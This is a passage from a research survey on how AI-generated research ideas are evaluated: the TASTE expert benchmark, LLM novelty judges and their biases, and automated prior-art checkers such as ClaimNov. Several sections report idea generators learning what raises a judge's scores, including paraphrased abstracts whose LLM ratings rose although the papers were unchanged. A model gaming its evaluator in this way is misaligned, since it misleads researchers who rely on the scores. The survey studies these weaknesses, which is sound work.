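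### TASTE: finding pairs that experts agree on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) was designed to test whether language models can choose between proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The only available answer key was expert opinion, so the team put most of its effort into making that opinion more reliable.

The proposals came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

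1. **Questions.** The team started with 93 human proposals for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. The model worked backward from each to a question that might have prompted it. After the team had added questions of its own and discarded unsuitable ones, 45 remained.
2. **Drafts.** The model wrote 80 proposals per question in batches of four, and a language model kept the best of each batch.
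3. **Selection.** An AI agent picked three of the remaining 20 for each question. It aimed for variety and for quality, which it estimated by how closely a proposal resembled any of the 93 human ones.
4. **Editing.** The model expanded each of the 135 chosen proposals and then compressed it to between 200 and 250 words.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the proposals. Four worked on each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

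To check the ratings, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers on the same question who had not been part of that discussion. The table shows how often they agreed on which of two proposals was better:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
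| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all comparisons, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, but it did so for judgments the researchers were strongly confident about, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one was unaware of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time or clearer writing might have settled these disagreements. But in 23% the researchers expected different results from the same technique, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently. For example, two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. One considered it a simple and necessary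 first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty, and they agreed to disagree.

For the final test, the team kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The proposals in a pair could answer different questions. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That reduced the set to 92 pairs built from 50 proposals.

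The team estimates that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. Because few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, the team usually compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. After the team dropped ties, 85 pairs remained. Using only people who had scored both proposals gives 83% agreement, but on just 50 pairs. Other choices about which pairs to drop would have given between 70% and 82%.

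Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels (38 and 27), so a model that fails the test may only have failed to predict their tastes. Other researchers' agreement makes this less of a worry, but all ten researchers came from two organizations in the same field.

In a separate exercise, the same team had researchers compare AI proposals with reworded human ones, without the precautions of discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time. A tie is informative only if the judges can reliably tell good ideas from bad, and these researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so we can learn almost nothing from this one about which proposals were better.

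### What 92 pairs can show

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the label in 60% of proposal pairs, and Kimi K3 matched it in 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

A model that guesses will be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 is at the edge of the range expected from guessing. It is also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. The actual scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is the spread that guessing alone would produce.

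Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But both results come from the same pairs, so the second is not independent support.

The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is better supported than the ranking of the models. The gap is 17 points, about two and a half times its standard error. The standard error somewhat understates the true uncertainty because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

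The comparison was not quite even, however. When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments before revising them, while the models had not. An author conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter argued that people needed more than ten minutes per proposal, and that the models needed more reasoning and a web search. Some of the models' errors also came from how the team presented the task, since five models did better on proposals for the same question when the question was hidden.

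Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 (51%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (48%) scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model that was right 77% of the time, as the experts were, would almost never score near 50%, so neither of these models is likely to match the experts at this task. The test would need about 400 pairs to tell a judge that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses.

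### What filtering may remove

TASTE scores models only on pairs for which a researcher was sure of a large difference. One objection is that this removes the most original ideas, because it is easier to be sure about an idea that changes nothing important. Suppose bee experts read the proposal to predict swarming with whale-call software. One thinks that swarming bees make sounds the software could detect, and another thinks it would pick up only noise. Nobody has tried this, so neither can be very confident, and the idea drops out of the test.

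The disagreements among the TASTE researchers support this worry. They disagreed most often because they expected different results from a technique, and an original idea is more likely than a routine one to depend on something nobody has tested. The proposals had also been filtered before the experts judged them. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the proposals most similar to human ones raised their quality but made them less novel, so the most unusual drafts may never have reached an expert.

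Two findings weaken the objection. First, some disputed cases remain, because the team did not require other experts to agree about each pair. On 16 pairs, most of the researchers consulted as a check preferred the other proposal. Second, the labels do not favor familiar ideas. When the team asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer, the models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. The researchers therefore tended to prefer proposals that the models considered newer, and also those that the models considered harder to carry out. Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because the researchers in this study were not giving out money and were told to mark down ideas that others had already published. The models' own preferences were almost unrelated to novelty, although they could apparently recognize it.

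Keeping every pair would not have solved the problem, since experts matched one another's unfiltered preferences only 53% of the time. An AI judge cannot learn much from labels that inconsistent, and testing it against them would reveal little about its ability. Filtering does, however, make failure on the test more informative than success. A model that cannot choose correctly when an expert sees a clear difference is unlikely to do better on harder cases, but a model that scored 77% might still misjudge an idea on which experts are divided.

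Another way to get usable labels is to ask experts a narrower question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, labeled with reviewers' scores for soundness alone. This separates the quality of a method from its novelty and importance, which reviewers may weigh differently. But a sound proposal can be decades old, so these labels cannot show whether a judge recognizes a new idea.

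## Can language models judge novelty?

Expert ratings are slow, expensive and noisy, so most developers of idea generators use an LLM judge instead. They use it both to choose among the generator's thousands of candidate ideas and to compare the generator with others. Such judges have agreed only weakly with experts. In TASTE, the best one matched 60% of the labels. Several studies from 2026 tested judges on novelty specifically and examined what changes their verdicts.

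### Two formats and the usual safeguards

In the pointwise format, the judge reads one idea and either scores it or labels it as novel or not. In the pairwise format, it reads two ideas and picks the more novel one. Pairwise judging can't show that both ideas are old, but it avoids having to define what a score of 7 means.

Evaluators commonly add four safeguards:

- **Swapping the order.** Some judges favor whichever idea comes first, so the evaluator asks again with the order reversed.
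- **Repeated calls.** The evaluator asks several times and takes the majority verdict.
- **Retrieved papers.** The judge also receives abstracts of related work.
- **Longer reasoning.** The judge works through the question at length before answering.

Swapping corrects a preference for one position and repetition reduces random error, but neither removes a judge's other biases.

### A test with easy pairs

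Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, built a test from ideas so far apart in novelty that a good judge should rarely fail. They collected three groups:

1. **Novel human ideas (154).** These came from papers that ICLR accepted for 2026 and that ranked in the top tenth of their area. Most reviewers had praised the paper's originality and none had disputed it.
2. **Less novel human ideas (145).** These came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth. Most reviewers had disputed the paper's originality and none had praised it.
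3. **Generated ideas (154).** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each in a single attempt, knowing only the research area.

The team used a language model to find the reviewers' remarks about originality. A PhD student checked 50 of them and agreed with the model's output on 47. The team also removed experimental results from the human-written abstracts, because a generator has no results to report.

The human-only test pairs the first group with the second, and the mixed test pairs the first with the third. The team ran six judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and changed one design choice at a time. They picked models whose training data ended before the submission deadline, so all six are older than the best models of late 2026.

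The wording of the question mattered most. This table shows the percentage of pairs that two of the judges got right, counting ties as half right. Guessing would give 50%.

| Question put to the judge | GPT-5.4, human-only | GPT-5.4, mixed | Claude Opus 4.6, human-only | Claude Opus 4.6, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more novel, by these criteria? | 85.4 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 88.0 |
| Reviewers judged one novel and the other not. Which one? | 85.4 | 94.8 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
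| Which is novel? | 78.2 | 45.8 | 75.6 | 86.0 |
| Reviewers judged one more novel. Which one? | 81.2 | 62.7 | 81.5 | 86.7 |

The second and third questions differ mainly by a sentence about reviewers. Removing that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the mixed pairs. If ties count as errors, its accuracy fell by 52.6 points. On human papers alone, the drop was about seven points, so someone who tested only those papers might have considered GPT-5.4 the steadier of the two judges.

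The perfect score in the second row may not measure novelty. The generated ideas never had reviewers, so a judge told that reviewers assessed one of the ideas can look for the one that resembles a real submission. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan to remove differences in style, and the shifts stayed in the same direction. But content can also reveal the source, because a real paper usually proposes something more specific than an idea generated in a single unaided attempt.

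The same instability affects comparisons between two generators. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with its own, it preferred Opus's in 38.3% of pairs under the first question and 66.9% under the second. Ties did not count as preferences for Opus's ideas, so Sonnet did not necessarily prefer its own under the first question. A developer could make Opus's ideas look much more novel by choosing the second question.

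### Why retrieval and reasoning helped so little

Giving the judges retrieved papers improved some of them by up to 16 points, left others unchanged and made a few worse. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered performance by at most seven points and sometimes improved it.

To find out why, the team read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In some, the judge matched each part of a novel idea to a different paper and rejected the idea as a combination of known parts, although it had labeled the same combination new before retrieval. In others, the judge had correctly labeled a generated idea routine, but reversed its verdict when none of the five retrieved papers contained the whole idea. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they framed novelty as relative to the papers provided.

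A stronger search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches and near-maximum reasoning effort, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two programs built to check novelty did worse than the cheapest plain prompt. These comparisons may understate the value of searching, because the team excluded papers from the six months before the deadline, and the reviewers could have known some of them. Other systems compare against earlier work more systematically, for example claim by claim.

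### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

The mixed test assumes that every generated idea is less novel than the human idea it is paired with. These human ideas come from top-rated papers that reviewers had praised for originality, so the assumption need not conflict with the Stanford study, in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than ordinary proposals that people wrote on request.

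To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest pairwise judge, had misjudged 25 of these pairs, including all 21 of its errors on the mixed test. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the AI ideas novel. If the professor had a 10% chance of preferring the AI idea in each pair, the chance of choosing the human idea all 30 times would be only 4%.

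This small check supports the assumption well, but it relied on one person, who followed the same instructions as the judges, including a warning not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. Generated ideas are often such combinations, so a judge with a broader definition of novelty might accept some of them. The assumption is also less safe for stronger generators, which the team used in some further tests.

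The finding of instability does not depend on the assumption. If a judge picks the first idea under one wording and the second under another, at most one choice can be right, whichever idea is more novel. Developers use both wordings for the same purpose, so a novelty score that depends on the wording is hard to interpret, even if predicting reviewers' opinions and judging novelty are different tasks and the two answers need not conflict.

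### Good reasons, wrong scores

A language model's explanation of its novelty score can look convincing even when the score is wrong. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, which contains 1,381 ideas reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers in those years scored novelty directly. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers nearly agreed on the score, and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). They then gave seven models abstracts of related work and had them score 277 of the ideas and explain their scores.

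The models' explanations contained most of the reviewers' arguments and very few invented ones. GPT-5's measured overlap with the reviewers was 90% for arguments about what was already known and 86% for arguments about what was new. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the models gave many more arguments than the reviewers did, and a long enough list will include most of what a reviewer might say.

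The models performed poorly. None correctly gave any idea a 1, and most of their scores were 3s and 4s. The best model was off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 without reading it would have been off by only 0.86. The comparison is slightly unfair because the reviewers had read full papers and their form asked about "novelty and significance" together.

Part of the problem may be how models turn a judgment into a score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes a method that reads a provisional judgment from a model's internal activity while the model reasons, then gives that judgment back to the model before it answers. The method improved results on RINoBench by 22.3% over strong alternatives and reduced models' tendency to give middling scores. It works only on models whose internal activity the evaluator can access.

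*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested written assessments instead of scores. It gave 19 models the novelty claims from the introductions of 1,684 language-processing papers and compared the models' comments with the reviewers'. The best model covered only about 27% of the reviewers' points. GPT-4o made fewer negative comments than the reviewers, while a model trained on peer reviews made more.

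NovBench's "relevance" score measures how closely a comment matches the authors' own description of their novelty. GPT-4o scored 3.70 out of 5, while the human reviewers scored 2.79. Repeating the authors' claims raises the score, even though a reviewer's job is to check those claims, which the models could not do from an introduction alone.

### Optimism and claims of novelty

Model judges also tend to approve flawed plans. Ho and colleagues tested 12 models on SoundnessBench, a set of proposals with reviewers' scores for soundness. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, a model's approval would raise the chance that a given proposal is sound from 50% to only 55%.

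Telling the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong reduced false approvals to 19.9%, but the models then approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 approved none of them. The original reviewers had seen experimental results that the models had not, so Ho and colleagues asked researchers to label 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

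The models do detect gross errors. When the team replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that did not fit the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Soundness is different from novelty, but a generator that relies on such a judge would accept many original ideas with weak experiments.

Wording may also influence judges. In the study of 99,245 articles, Kousha and Thelwall searched the abstracts for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach" and found at least one in about a sixth of them. Those abstracts scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher for overall quality on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field. In health and life sciences, the gap was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and almost nothing for rigor.

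This does not show that the phrases raised the scores. The papers that used them may have been more original. Longer abstracts also have more room for such phrases and may score higher for other reasons. Expert scores for the individual articles no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall could compare ChatGPT's scores only with each university department's average expert score, and could not tell whether ChatGPT had overrated the articles that claimed novelty.

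Experiments that change only a paper's wording give better evidence that wording affects LLM reviewers' scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which M. Li and colleagues had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions to make the novelty claims either bolder or more cautious. Bolder claims generally raised the scores from five LLM reviewers and more cautious ones lowered them, although the size of the effect varied by model. The submissions were all machine-learning papers, so the effect in other fields is less certain.

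### Do judges prefer their own models' ideas?

A model judging text may favor its own output, a bias researchers call self-preference. A high score for its own output does not prove this bias, because the output may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes several attempts to separate the two explanations. In one, researchers used tasks with checkable answers, so they knew when a model's own answer deserved to win. In another, researchers adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favored models from their own family. Judges also favored models that merely behaved like them.

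Other researchers have linked self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing is predictable to it, and it may rate that writing higher for that reason. If this also happens with research ideas, it is a particular problem for judging novelty, because the model would give higher scores to less surprising ideas.

Research ideas have no checkable answers, which makes self-preference harder to isolate. In Sternlicht and colleagues' mixed test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own ideas. With ties counted as errors, it was 39.6% accurate, compared with 74.0% on human-only pairs. But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, by 21 points, on the mixed pairs, so self-preference cannot explain the whole drop.

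A better test has several models judge one another's ideas as well as their own. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, published scores that allow a small version of it. Six models read earlier papers and proposed research questions, and two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also served as judges. These are their average scores for originality, from 0 to 3:

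| Judge | Gemini's questions | DeepSeek's questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.72 | 2.67 | 0.05 |

Both judges preferred Gemini's questions, so those may have been better. Gemini preferred them by 0.08 points more than DeepSeek did, and self-preference could explain that difference. For how non-obvious the questions were, the difference was only 0.01. Both judges also rated GPT-5.5's questions above their own. Any self-preference was therefore small, although two judges are too few to generalize from.

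### When the same judge selects and scores

Sinhahajari and colleagues also had two experts compare GPT-5.5's questions with those that the authors of 50 papers had actually pursued. The experts did not know the source and judged which question was less obvious. They preferred the human questions, while the LLM judges preferred GPT-5.5's:

| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Preferred the authors' | Tie |
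|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Part of this gap may come from how the team counted wins. GPT-5.5 wrote five questions for each paper, and it won if the judge scored any of them above the authors' single question. If a judge's scores varied at random around the same average for all six questions, one of GPT-5.5's five would get the highest score five times in six, or 83% of the time, barring ties. Gemini's 82% is therefore weak evidence that it scored the generated questions higher on average. The experts' complaint that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers does not depend on this count.

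The same problem arises whenever a generator uses a judge to pick its best ideas and the developer then reports that judge's scores. A judge's score reflects an idea's merit and the judge's own errors, so the top-scoring ideas tend to be those whose errors were most favorable. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true novelty and both follow bell curves:

1. The generator keeps the best of 100 ideas. On average, its score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.
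2. Its true novelty is only 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 standard deviation above the mean.
3. If the same judge scores it again and repeats its errors, the report will still show 2.5.
4. A second judge that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors would show 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Selection helped in this example, since the chosen idea is better than average, but the first judge's score exaggerates the gain. A second LLM judge corrects this only if its errors differ from the first judge's, and judges from different companies may both overrate confident wording or unusual combinations.

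Repeated revision makes the problem worse, because the generator can learn what raises the judge's scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by Kaneko (2026) with 640 manuscripts that had not been accepted at conferences. A program repeatedly paraphrased each abstract, using a language model's review scores as feedback. The paraphrases were meant to preserve the abstract's meaning. Ratings from three language models rose, even though the rest of each paper stayed the same.

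### What a judge would have to pass

A developer who wants to claim that one generator's ideas are more novel than another's would need a judge that passes at least these tests:

1. **It agrees with experts about generated ideas.** The test should include ideas from several generators, and the developer should report how often the experts agree with one another. Accuracy on human papers is not enough, as GPT-5.4's results show.
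2. **It gives the same answer to reasonable rewordings.** The developer should try several prompts and claim a difference only if it appears under all of them.
3. **It recognizes old ideas.** The test should include published ideas in new words. A judge that never gives the lowest score, like those on RINoBench, cannot identify an idea with nothing new in it.
4. **It responds to earlier work.** Its score should fall when the evaluator supplies a paper that already contains the idea, and stay the same when the paper is irrelevant. Liu and Zhai's tests for formulas work for judges too.
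5. **It ignores presentation.** Adding "for the first time", padding the text or having another model rewrite it should not change the verdict.
6. **It had no part in producing the ideas.** If a judge helped to select or revise them, a different one should score them, preferably alongside experts.

None of the studies described here tested a single judge on all six tests. Bao and colleagues trained a judge on expert preferences, which may help with the first test. Other teams train judges on citations instead. Even if a judge passed every test, its ratings could show only that the ideas would look new to specialists, who can all miss the same earlier paper.

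## How can one tell whether an idea has already been published?

One earlier paper that contains an idea settles the question, but an empty search does not. How much an empty search is worth depends on how often the search would have found the paper if there had been one. Let p be the share of a generator's ideas that somebody has already published, and s the chance that a search finds the earlier paper. After an empty search, the chance that the idea is old anyway is:

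p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose 30% of the ideas have already been published. If the search finds nine out of ten earlier papers, an empty result lowers the chance that an idea has already been published to 4%. If it finds half of them, the chance falls to 18%, and if it finds one in five, only to 26%.

Current search tools often miss existing papers. In *Idea2Prior*, Yang, Tao and Huang (2026) gave three systems 30 descriptions of ideas from known papers and checked whether the right paper was among the first five results. Their own system found it 16 times, after they reran some failed attempts. ChatGPT's Deep Research found it 13 times (12 on a stricter count) and Gemini's 11 times. On the ten vaguest descriptions, their system found two of the papers, ChatGPT's found three and Gemini's found one.

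A full proposal gives a search more details to match than a vague description does. But the search may still miss a paper that uses different terms for the same idea or leaves the distinctive part of its method out of the abstract. No two of the search systems tested shared more than 34% of their results at any level of difficulty, so using several systems should find more papers than using one.

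### Experts told to look for copies

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to presume that an AI-written research document was plagiarized and to look for its source, a task the Stanford reviewers were not given.

The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals, three on each of 12 topics, from Si and colleagues' generator, which was instructed not to copy the papers it retrieved. The other 14 were examples that the teams behind that generator and The AI Scientist had published. Twelve of the experts each chose three new proposals from five so that they could work close to their own expertise.

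They scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (its method matches an existing one step for step). A score of 4 meant the method borrowed heavily from a few earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources whether they agreed.

The experts made claims about 18 of the 50 documents (36%), and source authors confirmed the claims for 12 (24%). Only two documents scored 1. One proposal's "resonance graph" was an established technique under a new name.

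With 50 documents, a confirmed rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%. The sample was also not random. Gupta had examined ten of the published examples before the main study and found substantial overlap with earlier work in six.

### Why the instruction changes the verdict

People search longer for a source when they are told to presume copying. Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent more than an hour looking for the source of one document, about twice as long as the Stanford reviewers took to score five qualities. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source will usually notice one only if they happen to remember the paper.

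The instruction may also lower people's threshold for calling an idea copied, which would lead them to flag ideas that are merely related to earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in software, where someone who expects bugs finds more of them and others can then check that each one is real. Asking the source authors served as that check, but it was not neutral because they were told that the proposal was a suspected copy of their own work.

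The larger weakness is that nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way. When a peer reviewer raised this objection, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to find complaints of copying in old reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences. Reviewers had made a serious complaint about 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. But nobody had told those reviewers to presume copying, so the difference in instructions could explain part of the gap between AI and human work.

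*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports the opposite result from a different kind of comparison. According to an automated judge, one model's proposals repeated earlier papers less than human papers from 2026 did.

The finding still weakens the Stanford result. If a quarter of a generator's proposals closely follow existing methods, some of its high novelty scores came from reviewers who did not know those methods. The human proposals may also have benefited from this, to an unknown extent.

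### Finding the source is the hard part

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had a language model write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one paper. Two language models could detect the copying adequately only when the researchers gave them the source paper. Without it, they missed too many cases, even when they could search Semantic Scholar. OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from the literature, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, also failed.

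Comparing two texts was therefore the easier half of the task. The models in that test are now old, but the *Idea2Prior* results suggest that search was still a problem in October 2026.

### How a literature check works

Many idea generators include an automated check against earlier papers. One of the most fully described is the Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) presented in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. It works in five steps:

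1. **Split.** The checker treats an idea as having a purpose, a mechanism, an evaluation and an area of application. Other programs divide ideas differently. The one in *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) uses the framing of the problem, the core mechanism, the key insight and the area of application.
2. **Retrieve.** A language model writes search queries from the idea's keywords and from titles that a similar paper might have. A second search looks for passages that resemble the whole idea.
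3. **Rerank.** An embedding program keeps the 100 closest papers. A language model then sorts them by how many parts of the idea they share and keeps the top ten.
4. **Compare.** GPT-4o reads the idea next to the ten titles and abstracts, along with 15 examples that experts have already labeled.
5. **Decide.** The model answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives its reasons.

An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. It also counts if it combines these in a new way or applies them to a new area. This definition is generous, because the plan to predict swarming with whale-call software would pass unless the search found a paper that had already used such software on bees.

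The checker's labels matched the experts' on 26 of the 32 test ideas (81%). Labeling every idea novel would have matched the experts on 19. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.59, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The test was too small to rank the checker against other methods. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 91%, and the prompt from Si and colleagues' check, run on the same model, got 25 ideas right, one fewer than the checker. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who had also labeled the examples that the checker learned from. Because the ten papers for each idea were fixed in advance, the 81% doesn't measure how well the search finds relevant papers.

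A second test did include the search. Shahid and colleagues took 58 ideas that were not new, most of them from published papers, and changed how the checker chose its ten papers:

| How the checker chose the ten papers | Old ideas recognized |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, then reranking by the parts of the idea | 90% |
| Embeddings, then reranking by general relevance | 14% |
| Embeddings only | 10% |
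| Passage search only | 9% |
| Keyword search only | 5% |

On average, the lists behind the first two rows shared eight of their ten papers. One or two papers apparently decided most verdicts, which is expected when a single match is enough. But the test included no new ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### Scoring one claim at a time

ClaimNov, the program from Liu and colleagues that judges novelty claim by claim, runs a similar search for each claim. A language model rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage), and the program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. It then sorts the matches from strongest to weakest and takes an average in which each match counts half as much as the one before it:

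coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

Suppose the claim is that whale-call software can detect the sounds bees make before they swarm, and the three closest earlier claims have ratings of 4, 3 and 2. These convert to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25:

coverage = (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.0625) / 1.75 = 0.61

The claim's novelty is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

ClaimNov averages coverage over its matches, normally at least ten, which fits poorly with the rule that one earlier paper is enough to show that a claim is not new. If one of ten matches covered the claim completely and the other nine were unrelated, coverage would be 1 / 2.00 = 0.50, and the claim would count as half new even though an earlier paper had published all of it.

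ClaimNov therefore uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the score, to decide whether any single paper does substantially what the idea proposes. The model bases its decision on the claims, their closest matches and the abstracts.

### An audit of seven checks

Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing checks on 1,060 proposals about AI research. They gave each check a fixed pool of earlier papers instead of letting it search freely.

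| Proposals | Number | How the team made them | What a good check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers | 400 | Rewrote 100 recent conference papers as proposals, in four ways each | Rejects them, unless the source is missing from the pool |
| Disputed claims | 160 | Rewrote papers in which a reviewer had said that earlier work contained one of the contributions | Names the earlier work |
| Later-published ideas | 400 | Generated ideas that were not in the pool but partly matched papers published afterward | Accepts them |
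| Hybrids | 100 | Added a known contribution to a later-published idea | Accepts them and names the source |

The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest disguise started from a different problem, renamed everything, and changed the order and emphasis, so that a hurried reader would think the proposal was unrelated work.

The next table leaves out 20 disguised proposals whose pools contained no other papers. Its last column shows false alarms, which are new ideas that a check wrongly rejects as already known.

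| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected after the team removed the source | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
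| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The middle column shows whether a check was responding to the earlier paper. Si and colleagues' check caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected nearly all of them when the pool no longer contained the idea, so its perfect catch rate is weak evidence that it can recognize a published idea.

CoI-Agent, an idea generator with a built-in novelty check, did almost as well as ClaimNov. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two after accounting for many proposals coming from the same papers. ClaimNov's final verdict cost about a quarter as much as CoI-Agent's.

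### Why stricter checks reject more new ideas

Most new ideas contain old parts, and some resemble earlier papers more than well-disguised copies do. Lowering the similarity threshold for labeling an idea a copy will therefore catch more copies but also reject more new ideas.

Comparing an idea with more papers can increase the chance of wrongly rejecting it. Si and colleagues' check compares each idea with five papers, one at a time, and rejects it if the model finds any match. If the model wrongly reported a match in 10% of comparisons with new ideas, and its errors were independent, the check would reject 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of new ideas.

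Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed ClaimNov to reject a proposal if an earlier paper contained any one of the proposal's central claims. ClaimNov then detected every disguised paper, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 57%.

ScholarEval averages its comparisons with eight papers, so seven weak matches can outweigh an exact one. Its developers set no cutoff for rejecting an idea, and the one Liu and colleagues chose rejected nothing. With the best possible cutoff, ScholarEval would have caught 94% of the disguised papers, with 30% false alarms. AutoResearchClaw, which looks for shared words, caught 90 of the 100 most lightly disguised papers and none of the others.

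The results for CoI-Agent and ClaimNov show that a better comparison can reduce both kinds of error. When reducing one kind still increases the other, the right balance depends on the check's purpose. A developer with thousands of easily generated ideas can accept a check that wrongly rejects half of the new ones, but the same errors would distort a researcher's estimate of what share of a model's ideas are new.

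### Old ideas that nobody disguised

ClaimNov's 97% result comes from pools of at most 20 papers, including the source, whereas a real search has to cover millions. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools for 40 papers to about 200 papers each, the number of the most heavily disguised ideas that ClaimNov caught fell from 35 to 28.

ClaimNov did much worse on old ideas that a model had produced without being asked to copy anything. Claude Opus 4.6 matched hundreds of generated ideas to earlier papers that seemed to contain them already. ClaimNov was tested on 407 of these ideas and rejected only 18%. A simpler version, in which the judge read the closest abstracts instead of the list of claims, rejected 55%.

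Opus's labels were unreliable, so a person checked 15 of the ideas and agreed that nine were not new. ClaimNov, with a slightly different search setting, rejected one of the nine. The simpler version rejected seven of the nine, but also three of the six ideas the person considered new.

The later-published ideas had a similar problem. Annotators read 45 of them and judged that 17 were already in the pool, although the team had counted all of them as new. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 that the annotators confirmed as new and none of the 17 old ones. The 45 deliberately included doubtful cases, but Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of the full set was new. Part of ClaimNov's low false-alarm rate may therefore come from a general reluctance to reject generated ideas. (Whether later publication shows that an idea was new in the first place is a separate question.)

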